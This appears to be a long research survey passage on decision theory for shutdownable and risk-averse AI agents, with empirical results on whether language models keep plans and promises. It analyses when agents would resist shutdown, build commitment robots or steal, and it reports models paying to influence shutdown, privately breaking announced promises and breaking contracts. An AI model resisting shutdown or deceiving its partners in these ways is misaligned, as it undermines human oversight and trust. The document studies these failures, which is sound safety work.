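*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) formally defines the three kinds of chooser. Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. Let Vₙ(h) be the expected value of following a policy after history h, with the next reward weighted by d(n), the one after it by d(n + 1), and so on.

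- A policy is resolute if, after every history h, no other policy has a higher Vₙ(h), where n is the number of steps in h. The agent keeps counting from the start.
- A policy is naive if, after every history h, each action it takes is one that some policy with the highest possible V₀(h) would take. The agent restarts the count at every step and assumes it will follow the plan it now prefers.
- A policy is sophisticated if, after every history, each action it takes is best when the count restarts and the policy itself makes all later choices.

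With exponential discounting, all three definitions select the same policies. Skalse and Abate use a gym example to show how the definitions differ when d(t) = 1/(1 + t). The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, and 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. At the start, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from going home. The resolute agent buys a membership and exercises, the naive agent buys one and goes home, and the sophisticated agent goes home without buying.

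All three kinds of policy exist in any environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. Naive and sophisticated policies can depend on the current state alone, while a resolute policy may also need to depend on the time. Action values are unique under resolute choice, but two sophisticated policies for the same environment can assign different values to the same action, because those values depend on how each policy breaks ties later.

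### What behaviour reveals about the reward

Skalse and Abate use these definitions to study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They assume that the agent takes higher-valued actions more often but doesn't always take the highest-valued one. An observer with unlimited data can then work out how much the actions in each state differ in value, but many reward functions can produce the same differences.

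The gym example shows how serious this ambiguity can be. Suppose a second agent gets a reward of 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising, and nothing afterwards. If both agents are naive and discount hyperbolically, buying is worth 1 to each at the start, and exercising is worth −1 to each after the purchase. They therefore behave identically, although the first values exercise but puts it off, while the second gets no benefit from it. If someone used the inferred rewards to plan with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the plan would include exercising under the first agent's rewards but not under the second's.

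Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that is certain to end. The behaviour of each of the three kinds of agent leaves the rewards too ambiguous to determine the best policy under exponential discounting, unless the agent weights the next step relative to the present as the exponential discounter would. For naive and sophisticated agents, they also describe exactly which reward functions an observer can't tell apart. They leave that question open for resolute agents, whose behaviour in the same state can change with time.

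## Do AI safety proposals that depart from expected utility survive sequences of choices?

An AI system that maximises expected reward may have reasons to resist shutdown or to gamble on seizing power. Some researchers therefore want to give AI systems other kinds of preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that don't care when they shut down, and the research organisation Forethought proposes agents that dislike gambling with money and computing power. In infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and choice, agents judge policies by their worst case over a set of models of the world. Preferences that look harmless in a single choice can still lead an agent, over a series of choices, to give up resources for nothing or abandon the plan that made it safe.

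### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The theorems suggesting that agents will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown all assume complete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops that assumption. Thornley defines preferences behaviourally, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An agent satisfies "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, if it has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown.

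Suppose a POST agent is meant to earn money. It prefers a short trajectory that earns three dollars to a short one that earns two, but it lacks a preference between either of them and a long trajectory that earns three. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the long trajectory would need the same utility as both short ones. People can have similar preferences. Someone might waver between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A large enough improvement to one flavor would give that person a preference, but a POST agent lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths however much one of them improves.

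### The pump against incomplete preferences

A trader can try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. The agent starts with the short trajectory that earns three dollars. The trader offers to swap it for the long one, and then to swap the long one for the short trajectory that earns two dollars. The agent has no preference in either choice. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it has a one in four chance of ending up with the two-dollar trajectory, although it could have kept the three-dollar one.

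Thornley answers that the agent can choose resolutely, for example by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the short trajectory that earns three dollars, it refuses the short one that earns two and keeps the long one. Gustafsson considers it irrational for a preference to depend on the past in this way, but Thornley replies that a designer only needs such behaviour to be possible.

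The rule is a form of resoluteness because it violates separability. An agent that had never held the three-dollar trajectory would toss a coin between the last two options. But the rule requires less of the agent than resolute choice at the urn does, because it only settles choices in which the agent has no preference. It therefore belongs to the conservative version of resolute choice. It also works when offers are unexpected, since the agent has to remember what it has turned down but doesn't have to predict later offers. It fails if every remaining option is worse than something the agent gave up.

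The rule can also give the agent preferences that POST was meant to exclude, depending on the agent's history. After turning down the three-dollar trajectory, the agent always keeps the long trajectory over the short one, which by Thornley's definition is a preference between trajectories of different lengths. If the trader had started with a long trajectory, the agent would have ended up always keeping a short one.

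### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley expects competent agents to meet few choices of this kind outside training, because they can never be certain how long they will run. Thornley calls two prospects "same-length" if exactly the same run lengths have a positive probability under both. Resisting shutdown might lower the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but early and late shutdown would both remain possible. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never correct this by updating on evidence, and it might bet against that length on any terms.

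The derivation of Neutrality+, the rule that governs these choices, has four steps:

1. Thornley adds three conditions to POST. The agent prefers one prospect to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second, its preferences don't form cycles, and they aren't arbitrary in a precise sense. Such an agent has preferences only between same-length prospects.
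2. An agent that lacks a preference between several results doesn't pay to make one of them more likely. A customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. Together with the first step, this gives Neutrality: if one of two same-length prospects is at least as good given every length, and better given some length, the agent chooses it.
3. Among prospects of any single length, the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function for each length. The designer sets the scales of these functions by training the agent to be indifferent between certain mixtures. For example, the agent might be indifferent between earning an extra dollar if the trajectory is short and earning it if the trajectory is long, when both lengths are equally likely.
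4. Transitivity and a weak form of independence then extend Neutrality to cases where each prospect is better given some length.

The result is that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

Here Xₗ is what X yields if the trajectory has length l, and the sum covers every length with positive probability. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula.

To see how the fourth step works, suppose X has a utility of 5 if the trajectory is short and 1 if it is long, while Y has 2 and 3. Neutrality doesn't imply a preference between them, but it does imply that the agent prefers X to a slightly worse prospect that has 4.8 and 0.9 and makes both lengths equally likely. By the third step, the agent doesn't mind moving utility between lengths, so it is indifferent between this prospect and one with 2.5 and 3.2. That last prospect is better than Y at both lengths, so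 the agent prefers it to Y and, by transitivity, prefers X to Y.

The table applies the formula to three of Thornley's examples, with equal scales for the two lengths.

| Option | Short trajectory | Long trajectory | Chance of the long trajectory | Expected total | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Take quick profit | 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 | 2 |
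| Invest | 0 | 3 | 99% | 2.97 | 3 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 99% | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 1% | 3 | 104 |

The agent allows shutdown because resisting uses up resources no matter how long it runs before being shut down. It can still make long-term investments. But it steals, because it ignores that people will probably shut it down for stealing before it can earn 100 dollars. Thornley replies that people can shut down such an agent and retrain it to care about theft.

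The argument that these agents don't resist shutdown depends on the assumption that, for any given trajectory length, resisting doesn't make things better. Thornley expects this assumption to hold almost always. It can fail if the agent treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. If it expected to earn 10 in the long trajectory after resisting, resisting would score 10 and allowing shutdown 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

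### When resoluteness would make the agent resist

Neutral agents violate independence, as Thornley acknowledges, so they can later reverse their plans. In an example adapted from Thornley's, the agent earns one dollar in each of its first two steps. A coin flip then determines whether it gets good or bad news. After bad news, it runs for a third step and earns nothing in it. After good news, there is an 80% chance that people shut it down after two steps; otherwise, it earns three dollars in a third. The agent can pay ten cents to resist shutdown after good news, which lowers the chance of being shut down after two steps to 20%.

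| When the agent judges | Policy after good news | Average given two steps | Average given three steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | Allow shutdown | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Before the coin lands | Resist | 1.90 | 3.29 | 5.19 |
| After good news | Allow shutdown | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| After good news | Resist | 1.90 | 4.90 | 6.80 |

Before the coin lands, resisting looks good because it makes more of the three-step trajectories come from good news. After good news, this benefit is gone and only the cost remains, so an agent that re-evaluates its options then allows shutdown. A resolute agent that ranked whole policies before the coin landed would carry out its plan to resist.

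Thornley's answer to the money pump therefore has to be read narrowly, as a rule about options already turned down. A general disposition to stick to plans would sometimes lead an agent to resist shutdown. The rule doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the agent free to follow any preference it has when the news arrives.

An agent that doesn't stick to its plans may try to bind itself. In Thornley's version, it can build a robot in advance to resist on its behalf after good news. With equal scales, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. If it could resist just as well itself for ten cents, paying 40 cents for the robot would leave it worse off however the coin landed. The agent then has the same problem as the sophisticated chooser who pays to have the gamble removed at the urn.

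Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter. If the robot costs a dollar, the agent doesn't build it. Neutral agents also don't pay to hide their actions, so they would choose a cheaper, conspicuous robot even if building it made immediate shutdown almost certain. If binding itself were cheap and hard to detect, the agent would probably commit to shutting itself down at once after any news except the very best. Thornley makes the same points about a neutral agent that might rewrite its own preferences to escape money pumps. These replies depend on prices and human vigilance, so they offer weaker protection than a proof that the agent never wants to bind itself.

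### Training agents with DReST

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to observe or remember the lengths it chose before. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

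λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, and m is the largest total it could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it doesn't know what it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

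The first experiments used simple agents and a single gridworld, a small grid in which the agent moves between squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with new layouts. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar situations, each with five courses of action.

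They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it splits evenly between two lengths. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

| Agent trained with DReST | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

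The neural networks scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the higher-scoring networks from overfitting to the training grids.

The team also gave language models the option of paying to influence when shutdown would happen. DReST training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterward it almost never was. A neutral agent would never pay, so the trained models only partly fit the theory.

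The usefulness score also gives an agent full marks for collecting a coin worth 2 in a short run, even if pressing the button would have let it reach one worth 4. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a neutral agent would keep splitting its choices evenly between short and long runs, however many coins the longer run offered. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. Thornley replies to this kind of comparison that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, while a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. That makes the agent coherent, but its user still loses the coins. Thorstad also doubts that the arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown are strong enough to justify this loss, since an agent that cares about human wishes could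 treat a request to stop as a warning of catastrophe.

These experiments test separate choices, so they don't show whether an agent would avoid a money pump. DReST also works by hiding from the agent which trajectory lengths it chose before, but the rule against money pumps requires the agent to remember which options it turned down, so a designer would have to teach that rule separately.

### Risk aversion over total resources

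Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts from an AI that has turned out to have the wrong goals and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it simply wants as many resources as possible on average, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. Forethought recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's total wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α = 0.01, utility never exceeds 1, and 394 dollars gives a utility of about 0.98. The AI would therefore prefer a 51% chance of 394 dollars to a 50% chance of the whole universe. If it discounts future payments by 10% a year, a wage of about ten cents a day is worth about that much.

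This AI maximises expected utility, but not expected resources. Forethought concludes that it is immune to the usual money pumps and has no obvious reason to talk itself out of its preferences. It also doesn't need to be resolute, because its best plan remains best at every step. All this holds only if it applies its utility function to its total wealth.

A bet that the economist Paul Samuelson discussed in 1963 shows why. It offers an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. Suppose an agent weighs each dollar lost as heavily as 2.5 dollars gained. One round scores 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so the agent refuses it. But 100 rounds earn 5,000 dollars on average, and they lose money overall only if the agent wins 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.0004. The agent's rule, applied to the total, ranks accepting all 100 rounds far above refusing them, but an agent that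 applies the rule to each offer separately refuses every one.

Forethought's AI doesn't have this conflict. Samuelson's result implies that if such an AI refuses each of a set of independent bets, it also refuses the whole set. But with α = 0.01, it would pay up to about 36 dollars to avoid one round and about 3,550 dollars to avoid 100. Its utility is bounded above but not below, so the tiny chance of a large loss outweighs the near-certainty of a gain. It accepts the bet only if α is below about 0.0048. Forethought also considers an AI with α = 0.000001, which would accept. To make that AI cooperate in the takeover example, people would have to offer it about 3.94 million dollars, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system.

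Even with Forethought's utility function, an AI that judges each offer on its own can suffer a sure loss. Suppose it has α = 0.01 and already holds two of Samuelson's bets on the same coin toss, one that wins on heads and one that wins on tails. Together they guarantee 100 dollars, but the AI considers each bet on its own worse than losing 35 dollars. A trader can therefore charge it 30 dollars to take away each bet in turn, leaving it 60 dollars down instead of 100 dollars up. An AI that considered its total wealth would keep both bets.

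Forethought notes that agents with this utility function make the same choices whatever independent risks they already carry, so trainers can reward the right choice between two gambles without knowing the AI's other resources. For the same reason, tests with independent gambles can't show whether the AI is judging its total wealth or each offer alone. Designers can only tell by offering linked gambles, such as two bets on the same coin flip.

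Forethought discusses several other objections. Actual AIs can only approximate expected utility, which may leave them open to some exploitation, though Forethought argues that they couldn't fix this by changing their preferences. An AI that is almost sure a takeover would succeed may not accept any deal, and one with too high an α would prefer a near-certain chance of stealing ten dollars to working for a larger but less certain payment. Because of the missing floor, an AI that cared only about human welfare might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to cause human extinction to rule out worse fates. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

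The proposal also depends on whether an AI trained on small gambles stays cautious when it could take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. Those stakes were hypothetical, and researchers can't safely offer a model a real chance to take over.

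### Worst cases and infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is for agents whose models of the world can't cover every detail. Updating each model separately by Bayes' rule can overturn a worst-case policy, as it did for the government that consulted climate experts. Making the set of probabilities rectangular prevented the reversal but changed the government's first choice. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps the original set and gives each model an extra number for the expected utility from possibilities the news has ruled out.

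In the climate example, let q be an expert's probability of "medium", so that "low" has a probability of 1/3 and "high" has one of 2/3 − q. Once the government learns that sensitivity is not high, policy f pays off only if it is low and policy g only if it is medium. Both would have paid off if it had been high, so the extra number is 2/3 − q for both. The scores are now

f: 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which is 1/3 in the worst case

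g: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 for every expert

These are the same scores as before the news, so the government keeps to g instead of switching to f. The full update also rescales the scores, but this doesn't change their order.

The agent gives up separability in return. If neither policy had paid off when sensitivity was high, the extra number would be 0, the worst case for g would be 0, and the government would choose f after hearing the same news. The agent therefore has to know what it would have received, and what it would have done, in situations that can no longer arise. Its updated beliefs also contain part of its goal, because the extra number is measured in utility. If people correct the goal later, they have to go back to the original models and repeat the update, because they can't just attach a new utility function to the updated beliefs.

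## What training could make an AI system keep to its policy?

A designer can write a policy-level goal as a formula, but developers of large neural networks don't usually program a goal into them. They choose a way to score behaviour, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two algorithms can use the same formula and still train agents that act differently after a white ball.

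### Two ways to learn at the urn

Suppose the agent gambles with probability q after a white ball, and training adjusts q. A policy-gradient method runs many episodes, estimates how a small change in q would affect the score, and moves q in the direction that raises it. If the trainer scores policies from before the draw with r(p) = p², the score is

J(q) = (1 − 0.01q)² + (0.10q)² = 1 − 0.02q + 0.0101q²

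Starting from q = 0.5, one update has four steps:

1. The trainer runs a large batch of episodes. About 99.5% of them end with at least one million dollars, and 5% end with five million.
2. The trainer finds the slope of the risk function at these two probabilities, which is 1.99 at 0.995 and 0.10 at 0.05. An episode earns 0 points if it ends with nothing, 1.99 if it ends with one million, and 2.09 if it ends with five million.
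3. The trainer averages the points that followed each action after a white ball. Taking the million averages 1.99, and gambling averages 10/11 × 2.09 = 1.90.
4. Gambling earned fewer points, so the trainer lowers q slightly and recalculates the points from a new batch.

As q falls, the points approach 0, 2 and 2, the utilities that reproduce the resolute agent's choice in this tree. Training produces an agent that always takes the million.

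The method can also get stuck. J(q) is lowest when q is about 0.99, so an agent that starts out gambling more often than that will learn to gamble every time, which scores 0.9901. An agent first trained to maximise expected utility would start in that range.

An action-value method instead learns what tends to follow each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. If the method records the full distribution of outcomes, the agent can apply the rank-dependent formula after a white ball is drawn. The gamble then scores 1.65 and the million scores 1, so the agent learns to gamble regardless of what the orange balls pay. If the score were expected utility, both methods would learn to gamble, so the choice of algorithm matters here only because the goal violates independence.

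Where training episodes start matters as much as the algorithm. Suppose a developer saves computation by starting every episode just after a white ball. The policy-gradient score is then (1 − q/11)² + (10q/11)², and training pushes any q above about 0.11 up to 1. The same algorithm and risk function now train the agent to gamble. A developer who splits long tasks into short training segments may change the goal without meaning to.

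Action values can also support resolute choice if they discount each reward by its delay from the start. Skalse and Abate define a resolute version that takes the time step as an extra input. In their gym example, exercising after buying the membership has a resolute value of −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so an agent that learns this value exercises as planned.

### Learning from the worst outcomes

Training on CVaR, the average of the worst fraction *a* of returns, raises practical problems. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, Jeong and Hong (2026) describe one they call blindness to success. The usual policy-gradient estimate gives no weight to episodes with returns above the cutoff for that fraction, so if *a* is 0.1, the agent learns nothing from about nine episodes in ten.

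The gradient estimate can also be zero when the worst returns in a batch are all equal. In the earlier two-stage example, the agent had a 90% chance of getting 5 and otherwise chose between a sure 0 and a favourable gamble. If it takes the 0 in every sampled episode that reaches the second stage, and these episodes make up the worst tenth, the estimate is zero. Training then leaves the agent with a CVaR of 0, although gambling would give it 1.6.

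Jeong and Hong work on stopping problems, such as when to exercise a financial option. They begin training with a = 1, the ordinary average, and gradually lower a to its target. They also use the rewards the agent would have received by stopping at other times. On 24 versions of an option with several exercise dates, their method had the highest average CVaR and the shortest training time of the CVaR methods they compared. The only reward arrives when the agent stops, so the shortfall threshold stays the same throughout and the agent doesn't need to track past rewards.

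Starting from the ordinary average wouldn't help in the urn example. If the trainer began with r(p) = p and gradually changed it to p², the agent would first learn to gamble every time and then stay at that local maximum.

Human feedback seems to raise a further difficulty, because people usually compare single episodes, while CVaR depends on the whole distribution. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) avoid making raters judge a distribution by asking them only whether each new episode was better than a fixed reference episode. The algorithm uses these answers to estimate a reward function, then uses state augmentation to search for the policy with the best static CVaR under that estimate.

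Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that an adversary may flip up to C of the K answers. They measure regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy's CVaR. When the agent knows how its environment behaves, regret grows no faster than

(d/κ)√(K/a) + dC/(κa)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here κ reflects how strongly the rater's answers depend on the difference in reward. Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10, because an error about an episode in the worst tenth can count ten times as much. To limit the damage, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood combinations of features. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this weighting reduced regret.

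The division of work between the raters and the planner depends on what the raters judge. If they already mark down risky behaviour, the planner will penalise risk a second time. If they judge each step by what can still happen, they may reward the agent for abandoning its plan. Oesterheld (2019) analyses a related problem, in which an agent tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, so its behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's.

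### When the environment responds to the policy

The urn's odds don't depend on what the agent would do with a white ball, but some environments do respond to the agent's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study these in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. For example, other drivers may cut in front of self-driving cars that they know always give way. If a car tried always giving way on randomly chosen days, it wouldn't discover this, because other drivers wouldn't know which days those were.

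Bell and colleagues' simplest case is a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent box with a small prize. A predictor fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that one. If the agent takes one box with probability x, taking one box pays 10x on average and taking both pays 5 + 10x. Taking both therefore pays 5 more under every policy. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to take one box every time.

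Bell and colleagues prove that an action-value learner can't settle on that policy if its value estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles and it eventually almost always picks the action it values most. If such a learner settles at all, its policy is "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is best given that the policy is in place. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so a learner that settles gets 5 when 10 was available. Like a sophisticated chooser, the learner treats its own policy as a fact to respond to.

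The theorem assumes that the learner has accurate value estimates even for actions it no longer takes. A learner that stops exploring early can keep taking one box by accident, because it never learns that taking both would pay more, but a designer could hardly rely on this.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city he predicts it will choose. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, but a learner that almost always picks the action it currently values most can't do this. Learners that shift gradually towards higher-valued actions can do better. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations at each of many settings on a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. These learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In a version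 of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores -10 and a win scores 1, learners that mostly picked their highest-valued action kept cycling between actions, and the cycles grew longer.

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients for future work, but the calculation for Newcomb's problem is short. The usual method credits each action with the reward that followed it. It compares an expected reward of 10x for taking one box with 5 + 10x for taking both, gets a slope of −5, and trains the agent to take both boxes. The policy's expected reward is 5 + 5x, so the true slope is +5. The method misses +10 because it assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box more often as x rises.

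A trainer could capture this effect by comparing whole policies. A batch with x = 0.4 would average 7 and a batch with x = 0.6 would average 8, so the trainer would raise x. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which learners that assign values directly to policies converge on the best policy they consider. Scoring whole episodes is therefore enough to train a system to keep to its plan at the urn, but training updateless choice also requires letting the environment respond to each policy.

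Forgetting creates a similar dependence on the policy. In a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether they have already passed one. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for passing both. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the average payoff is 4x(1 − x) + x², which is highest at x = 2/3.

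At an exit, the driver can also average the payoffs that have followed each action there. Leaving is then worth 4x/(1 + x) and continuing is worth (4 − 2x)/(1 + x). The two are equal at x = 2/3, so the best policy is stable for an action-value learner. A learner that always picks the action with the higher estimated value still can't reach this policy, because continuing has the higher value if it always leaves, and leaving has the higher value if it always continues. These results are calculated and haven't been tested by experiment here, and Bell and colleagues list imperfect memory among the extensions still to be studied. DReST training relies on a related kind of forgetting.

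### What the training episodes need

For training to favour an agent that keeps to a risk-sensitive policy, five conditions should hold:

- The score depends on the distribution of outcomes over many episodes. If the trainer gives each final amount a fixed number of points, training favours expected-utility maximisation.
- Episodes start at the moment from which the designer wants to judge policies, and they include branches where the agent has no choice to make.
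- The agent can remember what those branches held, or can read a record of them. Suppose the two trees are equally common in training and the agent sees only a white ball in both. Taking the million in both scores 1.0121 in total and gambling in both scores 1.0101, so the agent learns to take the million even where it should gamble.
- Some episodes make the plan costly by the agent's later judgement. Otherwise, an agent that re-evaluates at every step earns the same score as one that keeps to its policy.
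- The prizes, odds and number of steps vary. Some episodes also correct a mistake in the original description, so that an agent that blindly repeats its plan scores badly.

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a language model under all five conditions.

### Do language models have preferences that reverse?

A model can reverse a plan at the urn only if its attitude to risk departs from expected utility. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure amounts almost entirely by expected value. It weighted probabilities almost linearly, which corresponds to r(p) = p, so it would probably gamble both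 before the draw and after a white ball.

Other results suggest that reversals are possible. The same model strongly preferred known chances to unknown ones, and some decision rules that produce this preference lead an agent to reverse earlier plans. When a prompt told the model to feel fear, its weighting of probabilities became strongly convex, like r(p) = p². However, Tak and colleagues tested single choices rather than plans, and their main score combines the four axioms.

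Evidence on discounting has the same limitation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures a model's attitude to delay by making it choose between two rewards at different dates. This method could reveal hyperbolic discounting. To detect a reversal, researchers would also need to record which reward the model plans to take, then offer the choice again when the earlier reward is due.

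### Do language models do what they planned?

A model can fail to act on its reasoning within a single step. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters to choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average payoffs, using a standard algorithm that balances trying new buttons against pressing good ones. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time.

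Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on their own reasoning. Both models lost less reward than before, and the smaller one tried more of the buttons. It also won more often at noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and its average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring a model's actions closer to what it knows. But the models had no earlier plan that conflicted with a later preference, so the experiment doesn't show whether training made them more resolute.

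On longer tasks, researchers can compare a model's plan with what it then does. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. They checked whether each run carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The share that did ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks, and it fell sharply as plans got longer. On household tasks in a simulated home, Qwen3.6-35B carried out 37% of plans with four or five steps in order, but only 10% of those with six or seven.

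Leaving a plan can be sensible when it stops working. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it could see the plan but didn't have to follow it, and 56% when software made it follow the plan without revision. When the software let it revise the remaining steps after each observation, it succeeded 63% of the time. The automatic check of step order agreed only modestly with human judges, about as well as the judges agreed with each other. That check measures whether the model kept to the order of the steps, so some of the departures it counted may have been improvements.

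Models can also change an answer when a conversation continues. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 19 older models flipped an earlier decision at rates from 1% to 85%. Of 12 newer models, six never flipped when the conversation carried their earlier state forward. The paper suggests that training on human feedback may encourage flips by rewarding models for "improved" answers, but its experiments don't establish this.

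### Do they keep promises?

Keeping a promise is closer to resolute choice, because it can go against the agent's interests at the time of action. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public promises in six economic games and let them choose their actions privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning it in their reasoning. However, because the promises were assigned, the models weren't abandoning plans of their own.

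A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separated private plans from public promises. Three models wrote a private plan, announced an action, saw the other players' announcements, and then acted. The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already written over 90% of the breaches into their private plans. Without those plans, a researcher would have mistaken these breaches for changes of plan.

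GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. In 27.9% of trials it announced the action it had planned and then took a different one. This looks more like a change of plan, but the model had just received the other players' announcements, so it may have been responding to new information, which dynamic consistency allows.

Contracts give both sides a reason to commit in advance. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. They cite resolute choice as one reason keeping the contract can be rational, since others may refuse to contract with a party that would break it. The models broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes. When the researchers told the models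 not to break contracts, or added penalties, the rate fell to 2.8–13.1%, and the models earned considerably less. This shows that models respond to instructions and incentives, which is different from ranking policies in advance and keeping to the best one.

### Separating resoluteness from other causes

A model may keep its word because it is resolute or because it fails to notice that circumstances have changed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment to distinguish several such causes. In a simulated office chat, an assistant promises one person that it will do something once a condition holds. In some runs nobody cancels the request, in some that person cancels it, and in others someone without the authority to cancel it tries to. The table gives results for when the assistant had no written policy about who may cancel.

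| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts after the person it promised cancels | Drops it, without checking, on the word of someone without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

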